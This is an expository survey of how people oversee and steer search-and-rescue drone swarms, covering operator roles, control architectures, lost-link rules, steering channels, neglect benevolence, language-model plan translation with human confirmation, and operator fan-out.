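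Asynchronous oversight suits a commander who sets goals and limits at intervals. For example, she might review the day's records at night and raise the heat threshold for the next day's flights.

The person who sets goals and limits also exercises anticipatory oversight. This resembles programming, because both restrict what the drones can do later. Baum and Laux distinguish them by asking whether the limit applies to a particular deployment and whether someone can revise it after seeing the results. The operator's boundary meets both conditions. A minimum distance between aircraft that the manufacturer has permanently fixed is part of the design. If the operator can instead adjust that distance for the valley, she has anticipatory control over swerves that happen too fast for her to stop.

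A commander who sets goals and limits is in the loop for the aim itself, because the drones cannot start a search without an aim. Baum and Laux say the same of a driver who gives an autonomous car its destination.

One person often fills several roles at once, and Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem. An operator who approves pictures keeps the process running, so she may lose the distance she needs to criticise it. After forty pictures in the software's order of priority, she may stop asking whether the order makes sense. Criticism is even harder if she could not form a view without the system. Someone who knows the valley only from the drones' heat map will probably share the map's errors.

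Baum and Laux suggest that another person at a higher level review patterns across many decisions, and that the software show where the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. Scharre suggests dividing the work by function, with one person monitoring the condition of the vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving high-risk actions. Both proposals require more people, although a main reason for building the swarm was to reduce the number needed.

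### Tool or teammate

Researchers disagree more about the word "teammate" than about any other name for a role. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) reports no consensus on whether AI can be a teammate, partly because definitions differ. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a literature review, describes teaming as the most interdependent form of collaboration, with an added element of social bonding. Few operators will form a social bond with a drone swarm, but other definitions of teaming are less demanding.

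In *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021), Lyons and colleagues describe an effort to extend research on human teams to partnerships with machines. They think machines can fill useful roles in a team, but concede that people do not yet treat most machines as teammates. For example, a pilot whose safety depends on an autopilot still sets heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift.

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reviews both sides and describes researchers who hold that a teammate need not be human, perform like a human or be perfect. On this view, a drone that covers a neighbour's strip without an order has done what a colleague would do. *Instrumental Robots* summarises a philosophical version of the argument by Sven Nyholm, who holds that a machine under human supervision acts together with its supervisor, so the theory of responsibility for joint action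 should apply to the pair.

Defenders can also argue that the operator and the drones adapt to each other. For example, the drones' software may adjust to the operator's rejections while she learns that it misses people under trees. The 2024 review illustrates the opposing view with the phrase "carpenter-hammer collaboration", which sounds absurd. A defender could reply that drones, unlike a hammer, can rearrange the work while the operator is away.

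Critics' first objection to the metaphor concerns responsibility. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) denies that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility and calls images of a human hand shaking a robot's misguided. Critics also say that the metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do better, such as searching huge databases. The 2024 review attributes this remark to Shneiderman, while SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* attributes it to the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whom Shneiderman cites.

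Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, prefers to call AI a tool or instrument. His main complaint is that "collaboration" credits machines with the work of the people behind them. In the valley, those people would include the ones who labelled thousands of thermal images so that the software could recognise a person.

Misplaced reliance is the more pressing danger during a mission. A drone may report only that it has photographed an area, without mentioning that it could not see into a ravine, as a human colleague normally would. An operator who thinks of the drone as a colleague may then conclude that nobody is there. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in SF Magazine, lists mistaken usage among the problems that arise when people treat human-like robots as peers or teammates. His warning applies less strongly to a quadcopter than to a robot with a face,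 but software that converses fluently could mislead people in a similar way.

Two-way exchange is a reason both for and against calling the swarm a teammate. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) observes that when information flows in both directions, it becomes hard to establish which member of a team made a decision. If the operator and the software have amended a plan six times between them, either could have caused the gap in which the walker lay. People place some blame on machines but tend to shift it to the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found this shift in morally ambiguous cases and traced it to a perception that AI has less autonomy. Calling the swarm a teammate would therefore not necessarily protect the operator.

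*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) places opaque autonomous military systems between people and simple machines. It compares their users to handlers, who work with something that acts independently but remain responsible for using it with care. The comparison fits a swarm fairly well, because the operator depends on behaviour that she does not direct in detail.

The two camps agree more about authority than their vocabulary suggests. In *Cognitive Superiority*, Norlander (2026) calls humans and machines "co-equal capability components", one of the field's strongest statements of the teammate view. But Norlander also holds that only humans command, while both humans and machines control. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* similarly argues that an AI teammate should not take control from a person.

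Much of the remaining dispute is about how calling the swarm a "tool" or a "teammate" affects designers and operators, which experiments could settle. A laboratory could give two groups the same interface, call the swarm a tool for one group and a teammate for the other, and compare how often each accepts a bad proposal. Whatever the result, the software can record who made each proposal, who accepted it, and what would have happened if no one had answered.

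### Central, decentralised and hybrid control

An operator in any of the five roles leaves some decisions to computers, and designers can distribute those decisions in different ways. Scharre orders the possibilities from the most to the least centralised:

- Under centralised control, every drone sends its observations to one planner, which assigns each drone a strip.
- Under hierarchical control, the drones fly in groups, each with a leader that assigns work within the group and takes its own orders from a higher level.
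- Under coordination by consensus, the drones vote or hold an auction, so that a strip might go to the nearest drone with enough battery.
- Under emergent coordination, each drone reacts to the others, for instance by avoiding ground where it can see another drone at work.

A central planner can often find a good solution quickly, but it needs enough bandwidth to collect all the data and send all the orders. An auction works with short messages. Drones that coordinate by watching one another need no radio, so an opponent cannot disrupt them by jamming. But they may need many rounds to reach a good arrangement, and their commander may not be able to predict the result. Scharre adds that central control can work poorly even with a perfect radio link, because detailed plans easily fail when conditions change. His 2015 article is an analysis and contains no measurements.

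Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich reduce the choice to central, decentralised and hybrid control. A hybrid architecture keeps mission-level decisions in one place and leaves low-level behaviour to the individual robots. The word here describes where computers make decisions, whereas the "hybrid system" of complexity theory is the commander and swarm together. They rate the three architectures on six qualities:

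| Quality | Central | Hybrid | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High | Medium | Low |
| Ease of human integration | High | Low | Low |
| Adaptability | High | High | Low |
| Efficiency | High | High | Medium |
| Robustness of communication | Medium | High | High |
| Tolerance of faults | Medium | High | High |

In their abstract, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich write that central control with backup command nodes and a mesh network outperforms the alternatives "across all metrics". Their ratings contradict this, because central control ties with hybrid control on efficiency and adaptability, and comes last on fault tolerance and communication robustness. The backups don't explain the discrepancy, since according to a note to the table, the two Medium ratings already assume them. In the discussion, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich claim that central control is superior on everything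 except communication robustness, which matches neither the abstract nor the ratings.

Their recommendation could still hold after the correction if predictability and human integration matter most. They do not assign numbers to the ratings, but if High counts as 2, Medium as 1 and Low as 0, central control scores 10, hybrid control 9 and decentralised control 5. If fault tolerance and communication robustness count double, hybrid control leads central control by 13 to 12. The order of the top two therefore depends on the weights, and the ratings summarise trends in the literature too roughly for a one-point difference to mean much.

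The paper is sounder where it describes the choice as a trade-off between tolerance of failures and ease of human oversight. But its Low rating for human integration under hybrid control is questionable, since the operator still has one place to send mission-level decisions. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich say only that integration is harder than under central control, which would also fit a Medium rating. With a Medium, hybrid control would tie with central control at 10 on the unweighted count.

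### Hierarchies among the robots

Scharre lists hierarchical control separately. A later paper, *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* (Varadharajan, Soma and colleagues, 2024), shows why it can be worthwhile, using a simulated radiation clean-up in which at least ten robots had to gather at each target. "Workers" tolerated radiation but sensed only their immediate surroundings and made no map. "Guides" had long-range sensors and drew maps but could not tolerate radiation.

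In an egalitarian swarm, workers searched by simple rules and drew others to a target by acting as beacons. In a hierarchical swarm, guides found the target and then led workers to it. In a third arrangement, guides and workers explored at the same time. The robots found targets quickly, but many workers got stuck on the way.

In the largest environment, an egalitarian team needed 64 robots to succeed in every run, while a hierarchical team needed only 12 (two guides and ten workers). The paper calls this a 400 per cent cost reduction, but a cost cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. Its cost figures imply that one guide costs as much as three workers. With a worker as one unit, the hierarchical team cost 16 units and the egalitarian team 64, a reduction of 75 per cent.

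A simple model helps explain the gap. If robots move at random over open ground, the expected time until one reaches the target is 1/(2ρsv), where ρ is the number of robots per unit of area, s the sensing radius and v the speed. For twelve drones over six square kilometres, with a sensing radius of 50 metres and a speed of 18 kilometres an hour, the formula gives about 17 minutes. In a valley four times as large, the same drones would need about 67 minutes.

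An egalitarian swarm has to search repeatedly, because its members keep no record of where they have been and each must find the target or detect a nearby signal. In a hierarchy, one guide has to find the target only once and can then use its map to lead workers there. Tests with real robots, in which guides delivered groups of four and six workers, broadly matched the simulations.

The hierarchy contained no human, so the experiment supports giving some robots better information and letting them direct others, but it does not show that one person should command the whole swarm. Varadharajan and colleagues called for hierarchies in which a robot's role changes with its knowledge, task and position. *RALLY* (2025) moved in that direction with drones that use a language model to choose among the roles of commander, coordinator and executor. Its "commander" is only a drone that holds firmly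 to its own choice, and no one has given it authority.

According to *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on hierarchical supervision of robot fleets, no universal measure reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will remain sound once execution begins. Operators therefore have to check plans during execution, but many existing methods give them only a static display or a plan to inspect afterwards.

### When the link to the command node fails

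Suppose the radio link between the command node and the drones fails with half the valley searched. The drones can still message one another. Ten minutes later, one turns back with a low battery and leaves half a strip uncovered. Another detects a warm shape just outside the boundary. The drones could cover the rest of the strip under the commander's plan, but they would have to change the plan to cross the boundary.

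Under strictly central control, where only the command node can plan, the drones can do neither. They have only their last orders and perhaps an instruction to hover or fly home. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich propose a backup command node that takes over automatically. If the commander has put an authorised deputy there, the deputy can make both decisions. If the backup is only a computer, it may be able to send a drone over the boundary, but it would still need permission to do so.

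Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also propose rules for delegating decisions and some local autonomy within broad limits. With these additions, the swarm can cover the strip by itself, but by their own definition it is then a hybrid architecture, at least until the link returns. In their comparison, they therefore credit central control with remedies that partly belong to the hybrid architecture.

A hierarchical swarm can leave the work to a lead robot on the spot. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, imagine an infantry platoon that moves on and leaves a few small robots to watch a building. A "chief robot" takes the mission from a soldier, divides it into tasks and revises the plan as reports come in. They expected poor communications and a busy soldier, so they wanted robots that could act by themselves when contact failed. In the valley, a lead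 drone would reassign the strip. The designer would also need a rule for choosing a new leader, in case the lead drone is the one with the low battery.

In a decentralised swarm, the neighbouring drones cover the strip as they would have done anyway. But if the walker calls home at a quarter past three, nobody can tell the drones, and changing their aim would mean changing the rules in each of them.

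Scharre prefers a swarm that plans centrally while bandwidth is available and switches to decentralised decisions when it is not. *GURU* cites CODE, an American programme in which DARPA demonstrated one mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. The trials indicate that aircraft can continue some missions without a link, but not which changes of plan they should be allowed to make.

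The effect of losing contact depends on the operator's role at that moment. Direct control and live supervision end immediately, and a teammate's proposals receive no reply. If a ground team needs the operator's approval to set out, it stays where it is, however promising the picture. But if the system uses a veto window, silence counts as consent, so every pending proposal would go ahead. Designers who use veto windows should make the software suspend them as soon as contact is lost.

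When the commander loses contact with the drones, they may act only within the goals and limits the commander set beforehand until contact returns, unless an authorised deputy can reach the drones. Norlander regards limits set in advance as the most important form of human oversight for armed systems.

For the valley search, a reasonable rule would let the drones divide strips inside the boundary among themselves until dusk, but not cross the boundary or change the aim of the search. The drone that detected the warm shape could store the picture and position, and a neighbour could carry them back into radio range. The commander might also name the ground team's leader as her deputy, provided the drones can verify that the deputy's orders are genuine.

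Somebody has to adopt a lost-link rule before launch. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) divides responsibility in human-swarm teams for crisis response among the mission commander, the operator and the organisation. The commander defines objectives, constraints and acceptable risk, and authorises the deployment. The operator monitors the swarm and decides when to intervene, and the organisation provides procedures and training. Under this division, the commander is responsible for the lost-link rule, although the organisation may supply a standard one. If nobody adopts a rule, the drones will follow whatever default a programmer chose, even though the programmer had no authority over the search.

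Longo lists questions for developers and emergency organisations, including what a swarm keeps doing after it loses its operator. He says "not decided yet" is often the most useful answer, because it identifies a choice that people can still make well. This is true during development, but an undecided rule is a hazard once the drones are flying.

When the link returns, the operator's map may be half an hour out of date. Before she sends new orders, she needs a record of what the drones changed and who ordered each change. If a deputy has been in charge, the commander should have decided beforehand when the deputy's authority would end. Otherwise, two people could each reasonably believe the decision was theirs and give the same drones conflicting orders.

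## How a person steers a swarm

An operator can't tell every drone in a swarm where to fly, so she changes something that affects many drones at once and lets their own rules handle the rest. *Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, a project description from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, lists three things a person can alter: the behaviour of a few members called leaders, the control laws the members follow, or the environment they operate in. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) lists four, because it separates adjusting a number inside a rule from switching robots to a different rule.

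### Four channels of influence

Many swarm rules contain numbers that the operator can set. In a typical flocking rule, each drone moves away from neighbours that are too close and towards neighbours that are too far away. If the operator in the valley wants a wider search, she enters a larger distance, the command node broadcasts it, and the drones drift apart until they reach the new spacing. It is hard for her to predict how a number that governs each drone will affect the shape of the whole swarm. If she sets the distance beyond radio range, the swarm may split into groups that can't communicate with one another. Kolling and colleagues call this arguably the most indirect form of influence. They describe an earlier proposal by Kira and Potter in which the operator specifies a value for the whole swarm and the software learns what each robot must do to produce it, but nobody had tested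 it in a comprehensive user study.

She can also switch drones between behaviours stored on board, such as "spread out", "come here" and "stop". She draws a box around some drones on her screen and picks a behaviour, and those drones keep following it wherever they go. She needs to know where the drones are and which behaviour will have the effect she wants. A common mistake would be to forget a group. For example, four drones that she told to fly north along the stream will keep flying north after they pass the part she cared about.

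An operator can steer a swarm by piloting one or two leader drones while the others follow by their usual rules. She needs to know how strongly the followers respond and how long a turn takes to reach them. If the drones fly in a line and each one keeps adjusting its heading towards the average of its neighbours' headings, the leader's turn spreads like heat along a metal bar. A line twice as long therefore takes roughly four times as long to come round, and an operator who sees no response at the far end may turn the leader again too soon. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* sets the goal of teams that people can manage efficiently and that still cope with unreliable parts. Relying on leaders makes it harder to cope with unreliable parts, because a swarm that follows one drone will have trouble if that drone fails.

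Finally, she can alter the environment. Some researchers have used physical gates to direct simple robots, but operators usually place virtual markers, such as a beacon on the map or an artificial version of the scent trails that ants leave. Any drone that comes within range of a marker adopts the behaviour attached to it. The operator doesn't need to know where the drones are, because the command node can broadcast the signal to everything in an area, but she does need to know the ground and which drones are likely to pass. A beacon affects every drone that comes near it until she removes it. This is useful for a lasting hazard such as a cliff, but a forgotten beacon can keep pulling drones away from the search.

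### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Kolling and colleagues compared selection with beacons in a simulation. They recruited 32 participants, mostly students, from the University of Pittsburgh campus, and each used only one of the two methods. After 25 minutes of training, each participant flew seven five-minute missions. Targets holding information appeared at random places on a map, about one every four seconds. Robots collected information from nearby targets, and a target with no robot nearby gradually lost its value. The score was the amount of information that reached a base station. Robots could communicate only over short distances, so some had to stay behind to relay messages.

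Both groups of participants could use the same seven behaviours: stop, approach a point, leave it, gather, spread out, move at random, or fly in one direction. With 100 robots, participants who selected robots scored 779 on average and those who placed beacons scored 627. Selection users gave 56 instructions per mission, each affecting about 10 robots, while beacon users gave 39, each affecting about 30. Among beacon users, those whose instructions affected more robots tended to score lower. Beacons seem to have been too imprecise for this task, since they also changed the behaviour of robots that were already doing something useful.

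The advantage of selection depended on swarm size. Kolling and colleagues also tested swarms of 50, 150 and 200 robots, making each robot weaker as the number rose so that overall capability stayed about the same. With 50 robots, beacon users did slightly better. Scores fell with both methods in larger swarms, but they fell faster with beacons.

The experiment also included swarms with no operator. The table shows the average percentage of the available information each arrangement collected with 100 robots. "Random" robots wandered and changed direction when they hit something. "Random with seeking" robots also went to any target they sensed. "Spread and call" robots pushed away from one another and from obstacles, and called their neighbours to a target.

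| Map | Human, selection | Human, beacons | Random | Random with seeking | Spread and call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 49.0 | 38.4 | 64.3 | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| Two rooms | 37.5 | 32.8 | 43.6 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Scattered obstacles | 35.6 | 30.6 | 33.6 | 40.0 | 60.4 |
| Corridors and rooms | 35.4 | 30.3 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Mixed obstacles, map not given | 36.5 | 33.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 | 61.2 |

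On open ground, the participants would have scored higher if they had left the robots alone. Every robot began each mission in random motion, so the "random" column gives the score without any intervention, and it is well above both human columns. However, the random swarm with seeking scored 56 per cent lower on the map of corridors and rooms than on open ground, while participants who used selection scored 28 per cent lower. Kolling and colleagues concluded that human operators adapt better to complex environments than simple autonomous swarms do.

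The word "simple" is important in that conclusion, because the spread-and-call swarm beat the participants on all five maps. Its score was 18 per cent lower on the mixed map than on open ground, while the score of participants who used selection was 26 per cent lower. Beacon users' score fell by only about 12.5 per cent, but they had scored much less on open ground. On the three maps with scattered obstacles, corridors or both, the participants' results did not differ significantly from those of the two random swarms.

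The comparison also put the participants at a disadvantage. The programmers knew the exact task when they wrote the autonomous rules, but the participants had no "seek" behaviour, and imitating one with beacons would have taken about 225 actions in five minutes. The simulated robots also recognised every target they sensed, whereas in a real search somebody usually has to judge whether a warm shape is a person. Practice may matter too. One experienced operator, who had helped to program the system, collected 72 per cent on open ground using selection, but a single person's result is weak evidence.

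Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, use this experiment to argue that people should have more supervisory roles and less low-level control. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no participant supervised a swarm that could already seek targets by itself. Kolling and colleagues left that combination an open question.

### Waiting before the next order

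An operator can also do harm by giving a good order at the wrong moment. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone after an order so that its algorithms can stabilise. Designers of other robot systems usually assume that a system's performance declines when its operator ignores it. In a lecture, Sycara (2016) contrasted this older idea, called neglect tolerance, with swarms, where delaying an input may improve performance.

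Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. They proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear dynamical systems, in which the rate of change is a weighted sum of the current state and the operator's input. They also gave an algorithm for calculating the best time for the next input.

A simple case with invented numbers shows how a delay can help. The drones are 20 metres apart and the operator has just ordered a spacing of 100 metres. She then decides that she wants 40. Suppose that the difference between the actual and the ordered spacing halves every minute. If s₀ is the spacing when an order arrives and g is the ordered spacing, the spacing after t minutes is:

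s(t) = g + (s₀ − g) × 2^(−t)

If she orders 40 metres at once, the drones start 20 metres short and need about 4.3 minutes to come within a metre of it. If she lets the first order run, the spacing after t minutes is 100 − 80 × 2^(−t), which reaches 40 metres after only 25 seconds because the drones move faster towards a more distant target. If she gives the second order at that moment, they are already in place. But if she waits another minute, the spacing will have grown to 70 metres and the whole manoeuvre will take 6.3 minutes, longer than if she had ordered 40 metres at once.

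In other cases the swarm has to settle first. Suppose the drones have just changed formation and their spacing is wrong by 32 metres. The error halves every 30 seconds while they hover, but only every 4 minutes while they travel. The next search area is 5 minutes away, and the search can begin when the drones have arrived and the error is down to 1 metre, which takes five halvings. If the operator waits w minutes before sending them, for any w up to 2.5, the total time in minutes is:

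T = w + the larger of 5 and 4 × (5 − 2w)

With no wait, T is 20 minutes. The best wait is just under 2 minutes, which brings T down to just under 7. Sending the drones a minute earlier raises the total to nearly 14 minutes, but sending them a minute later raises it only to about 8.

An anxious supervisor is likely to send corrections too early. A swarm often looks disorderly just after an order, and a supervisor who mistakes the disorder for a fault may try to correct it. The correction disturbs the drones again, which makes another seem necessary. She needs to know how far the swarm has got as well as to be patient, because in the spacing example a long wait was worse than none.

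A later experiment suggests that people can learn this. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, had people change a swarm's shape and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. The participants learned to approximate it, and their performance could improve when displays showed the "consensus variables", the quantities on which the robots converge, such as a common heading. In the valley, a bar that fills as the drones reach their spacing might be more useful than twelve moving dots.

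Walker and colleagues asked people to guide a swarm to targets over a delayed link. The operators used two different waiting strategies, which exploited neglect benevolence equally well. The link delay made control harder, but a display that predicted the swarm's state helped to remove that effect.

Neglect benevolence concerns how well a swarm performs a task, so it is no reason to delay an emergency order. If a rescue helicopter enters the valley, the operator should stop the drones immediately, even if this spoils their formation.

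### Shepherding

A sheepdog moves a flock without giving any sheep an instruction, because sheep move away from dogs and stay close to one another. Shepherding applies this principle to robots. A few guiding agents, which may be robots or points that exist only in software, move the rest by attracting or repelling them. A guide that works like a dog first circles behind the strays and pushes them back to the group. It then moves to the side of the group opposite the destination and drives the group toward it.

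The operator can therefore work at a higher level than someone who pilots a leader. She gives the guides a destination, and their software handles the circling and driving. The other robots need little equipment, since they only have to sense their neighbours and the guides. This method would suit a large group of cheap robots better than the twelve search drones, which can all accept orders directly.

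Michael Goodrich's group at Brigham Young University compared two ways of steering a swarm in a model of animal flocking. A person continuously controlled either a leader that the others followed or a predator that they fled. According to Kolling and colleagues' summary, leaders were more effective at influencing a coherent flock, while predators could divide a flock into smaller groups.

That ability to divide a group is useful when the operator wants two search parties but is otherwise a hazard. A guide that approaches too fast or too close to the centre can scatter the robots it is meant to move. The operator has to know how the robots react to a guide and whether any have drifted out of its influence. She also has to watch the ground ahead, since robots fleeing a guide may crowd into a dead end.

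### Plays

Steering through any of these channels can take many separate actions. A play combines them into a named plan that the commander selects and adjusts. The term comes from team sports, where a coach calls a move the players have rehearsed. Operators in OFFSET, a series of DARPA field exercises with large swarms, used a similar library of tactics.

A play for the valley might be called "follow the path". Its designer specifies in advance that some drones fly low along the path, two search the ground on either side, and one climbs to relay messages. The designer also sets default values and a condition for ending the play. The commander calls the play by name, marks the path, raises the number of low-flying drones from four to six because the walker probably stayed on the path, and starts it. The software then chooses the individual drones and sets their behaviours and parameters.

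Calling a play is quick, and testers can try each one many times before anybody relies on it. The commander must know what the play does, which of its values she can change and when it will end. A play can fail when the situation differs from the one its designer had in mind. If the path has flooded and the walker has gone uphill, "follow the path" will send the drones to search the wrong ground. Two plays can also compete for the same drones, so the software needs a rule for which play takes priority. Adding plays to the library covers more missions but makes it harder to remember under pressure.

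### Language models that turn orders into plans

A language model could let the commander describe a plan that is not in the library. She might ask for two drones to search the ruined sheepfold for body heat and a third to stay high enough to relay the signal. Software must then turn this request into routes, sensor settings and assignments. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 use different checks to stop a bad translation from reaching the robots.

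The system described in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on the operator's approval. The operator speaks or draws on a picture, and the software converts the request into a form with fields for the task, target, priority, constraints and area. A language model writes a plan as computer code. The operator sees a plain summary, the model's stated reasoning and the code, and nothing flies until she confirms the plan. If she rejects it and gives a reason, the model treats the reason as a constraint and writes a new plan.

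Ten people with varying experience of operating drones tested the system in a simulator. Three simulated drones had to map a disaster zone, find survivors and maintain a radio link. Each person attempted ten randomly generated scenes with each of four methods, for a total of 400 trials. The full system succeeded in 94 per cent of its trials, and operators who wrote the code by hand succeeded in 87 per cent. The same system without the operator's confirmation succeeded in 62 per cent. The basic language model, without special knowledge or worked examples, succeeded in 11 per cent.

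Hand-written Python is a weak baseline, because few rescue teams would program their drones during a mission. The comparison shows that the system is faster than coding (463 seconds against 1,295), but not that speech is better than a good map display or a set of plays. Ji and colleagues also report that workload fell by 42.9 per cent, but the score fell by 42.9 points, from 71.2 to 28.3, which is about 60 per cent. They state that confirmation completely removes the risk of errors introduced by the model during execution, but this claim is too strong because the system failed in 6 per cent of trials.

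The most useful result is that confirmation helps, although part of the benefit may come from the operator adding information the model lacked, not just checking the plan. Without confirmation, 19 per cent of trials failed because a drone entered a wind zone that had appeared after the start. Ji and colleagues give an example of helpful feedback in which an operator receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest quadrant.

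A second way to check a plan is to test the order of its steps mathematically. *Melding LLM and temporal logic*, whose operator approves the language model's plan in stages, does this with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. A typical rule has the form:

□(observed → ◇response)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". If the event is finding an injured person and the response is a rescue, the rule requires that a rescue eventually follow every such find. Software converts the rules into an automaton, which represents every permitted order of tasks. An optimiser assigns the tasks to robots, and a monitor tracks progress through the automaton.

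In simulated chemical-plant emergencies, this system completed 96 per cent of tasks, compared with 76 per cent for the best rival method. One operator supervised 40 robots in an 11-minute run that covered 41 tasks and required 140 operations at the interface. In a separate study with 18 volunteers, mostly non-specialists, the system cut the non-specialists' planning time from 101 seconds to 48. Physiological stress fell by 11.2 per cent, according to the body of the paper. The abstract gives the reduction as 49 per cent, but that figure comes from a questionnaire about workload.

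The researchers then tested real robots in a model industrial plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. Three operators directed two drones, four wheeled robots and two legged robots, which completed all eight tasks in ten minutes. This shows that the software can run on physical robots, but it doesn't reproduce the simulation's result of one person supervising 40 robots. A motion-capture system also helped the robots locate themselves, and the design assumes uninterrupted communication.

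Temporal logic guarantees only that a plan follows its written rules. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a rescue after dark would satisfy the rule above. If the camera software mistakes a sun-warmed rock for a casualty, a plan that follows every rule can still send the robots to it. People therefore remained important. When the researchers removed human verification, the plans' quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9.

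*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) limits the actions available to the language model. The system translates a spoken or typed command into English, and a safety filter rejects commands that are dangerous or outside the swarm's purpose. The model then arranges approved actions and conditions into a behaviour tree, a branching plan that tells a robot what to do next and what to try if that fails. A separate program called a parser checks the tree against a whitelist of permitted actions. If the tree contains anything else or its format is wrong, the robots do not run it.

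Majeed and Majid screened eleven fairly small language models and trained one of them further on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. They then tested it on 50 commands outside the training set. Before this training, the parser accepted none of the trees the model produced without examples in its prompt. Afterwards it accepted 72 per cent, or 98 per cent if the prompt included two examples. The parser is still necessary because 28 per cent of the trees produced without examples were invalid.

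These figures measure whether the robots could run a tree, not whether the tree would find a missing walker. Majeed and Majid also measured how closely each tree's text resembled a reference answer, but a different tree might work just as well. They did not test the safety filter separately, and they used no real robots. A whitelist can't detect a wrong choice among permitted actions. For example, the model could use only actions on the list and still send the drones into a gully the operator told them to avoid.

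*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to set up gesture commands before a mission. The operator makes a hand gesture to a camera and explains in ordinary words what the robots should do when they see it. The model writes code for this, and the software checks that the code will run before sending it out. The operator can try the result in a simulator and ask for changes. During the mission, the software only has to recognise the gestures, and the model writes no new code unless the operator asks for an update.

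In 270 trials of the code generator, 91.4 per cent of the results were close enough to behaviours the researchers had programmed by hand. The gesture recogniser identified 619 of 656 test gestures correctly, so roughly one in eighteen could have triggered the wrong behaviour. Three operators then directed 50 simulated robots through tasks such as pushing a ball into a goal, and completed all 18 trials. Random errors in the robots' wheel speeds made some tasks much harder. One operator moved two balls into two goals in 125 seconds with 26 gestures, but needed 720 seconds and 205 gestures with the wheel errors.

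The tests with real robots were short demonstrations, one with four small ground robots and one with six. A central computer tracked the robots and sent their motor commands, so the robots did not coordinate among themselves. The operators also had a view from above, which Nazzari and colleagues regard as highly unlikely in practice.

| System | Main check before the robots act | Evidence from simulation | Evidence from real robots |
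|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Operator confirms the plan | 10 operators, 3 drones, 400 trials across four methods | None |
| *Melding LLM and temporal logic* | Rules on the order of tasks, with human verification | 1 operator with 40 robots; separate study of 18 volunteers | 3 operators with 8 robots |
| Majeed and Majid | Safety filter, whitelist and parser | 50 test commands, scored as text | None |
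| Nazzari and colleagues | Code check and a trial run in a simulator | 3 operators with 50 robots, 18 trials | Demonstrations with 4 and 6 robots |

### Whether plain language conveys intent

Ordinary language can express things that a map or a menu of behaviours cannot, such as reasons and exceptions. For example, the operator can say that the walker dislikes heights and would have taken the lower path unless it was flooded. If that path is flooded, software given the whole sentence could propose the upper path, but software given only a drawn boundary would have no basis for doing so.

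But a sentence can also leave out details without anyone noticing. If she says "stay clear of the power line", the drones need to know how far away to stay. On a map, she would have to draw a strip of some width, but a language model can fill in a distance without asking her. It may use 20 metres when she meant 200, and her order will sound complete either way. Human subordinates also get incomplete orders, but they often know the work well enough to ask for the missing detail.

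The code-generation trials in *Auto-HSI* support this concern. When the prompt described a new formation in detail, the models produced the right shape in 22 of 24 trials. With less detail, they succeeded in 33 of 48. The models still produced a formation when details were missing, so an operator would have had to look at the robots to discover the mistake. In a demonstration, an operator did discover a mistake this way, after asking for two ways of deforming the group and finding that both gestures did the same thing. The operator described the problem, and the model corrected it in 25 seconds. The correction was easy because the operator could see all the robots and nothing was at stake.

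None of the automatic checks would reliably catch such an error. A parser finds forbidden actions, temporal logic finds a forbidden order of events, and a code check finds programs that will not run. A plan can pass all three and still not be what the commander wanted. Her own review is therefore the main protection, and it depends on what she sees and on whether she keeps checking once many good plans have led her to trust the system. The trials by Ji and colleagues reveal little about this because every scene had the same three objectives. The operators did not have to express an unfamiliar aim and check whether the model had interpreted it correctly.

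A better test would give operators orders with a known ambiguity and count how often they noticed a wrong interpretation before approving it. The results would probably depend heavily on the interface. A summary written by the same model could repeat "stay clear of the power line" and look correct. If the screen showed the power line with a 20-metre strip beside it, the operator could see the planned clearance and widen it.

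Plain language seems best suited to aims, reasons and exceptions, while a drawing or a number is safer for boundaries, distances and deadlines. The operator should give the order to stop with a physical button or a fixed command, not through a language model, so that the order has only one meaning and the operator doesn't have to wait for software to interpret it.

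## How many robots one person can command

The number of drones the operator can direct depends on how she steers them. Drawing a boundary takes her no longer for thirteen drones than for twelve, but the thirteenth will also send her pictures to judge. Researchers call the number of robots one operator can direct effectively "fan-out" and usually estimate it from two lengths of time.

### Interaction time and neglect time

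Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to a robot to get it working acceptably. Neglect time is how long the robot then keeps working acceptably without her. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, describe a cycle in which the operator raises a robot's performance above a threshold, then turns to other robots while it declines. If every robot needs the same attention, the basic formula is:

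fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

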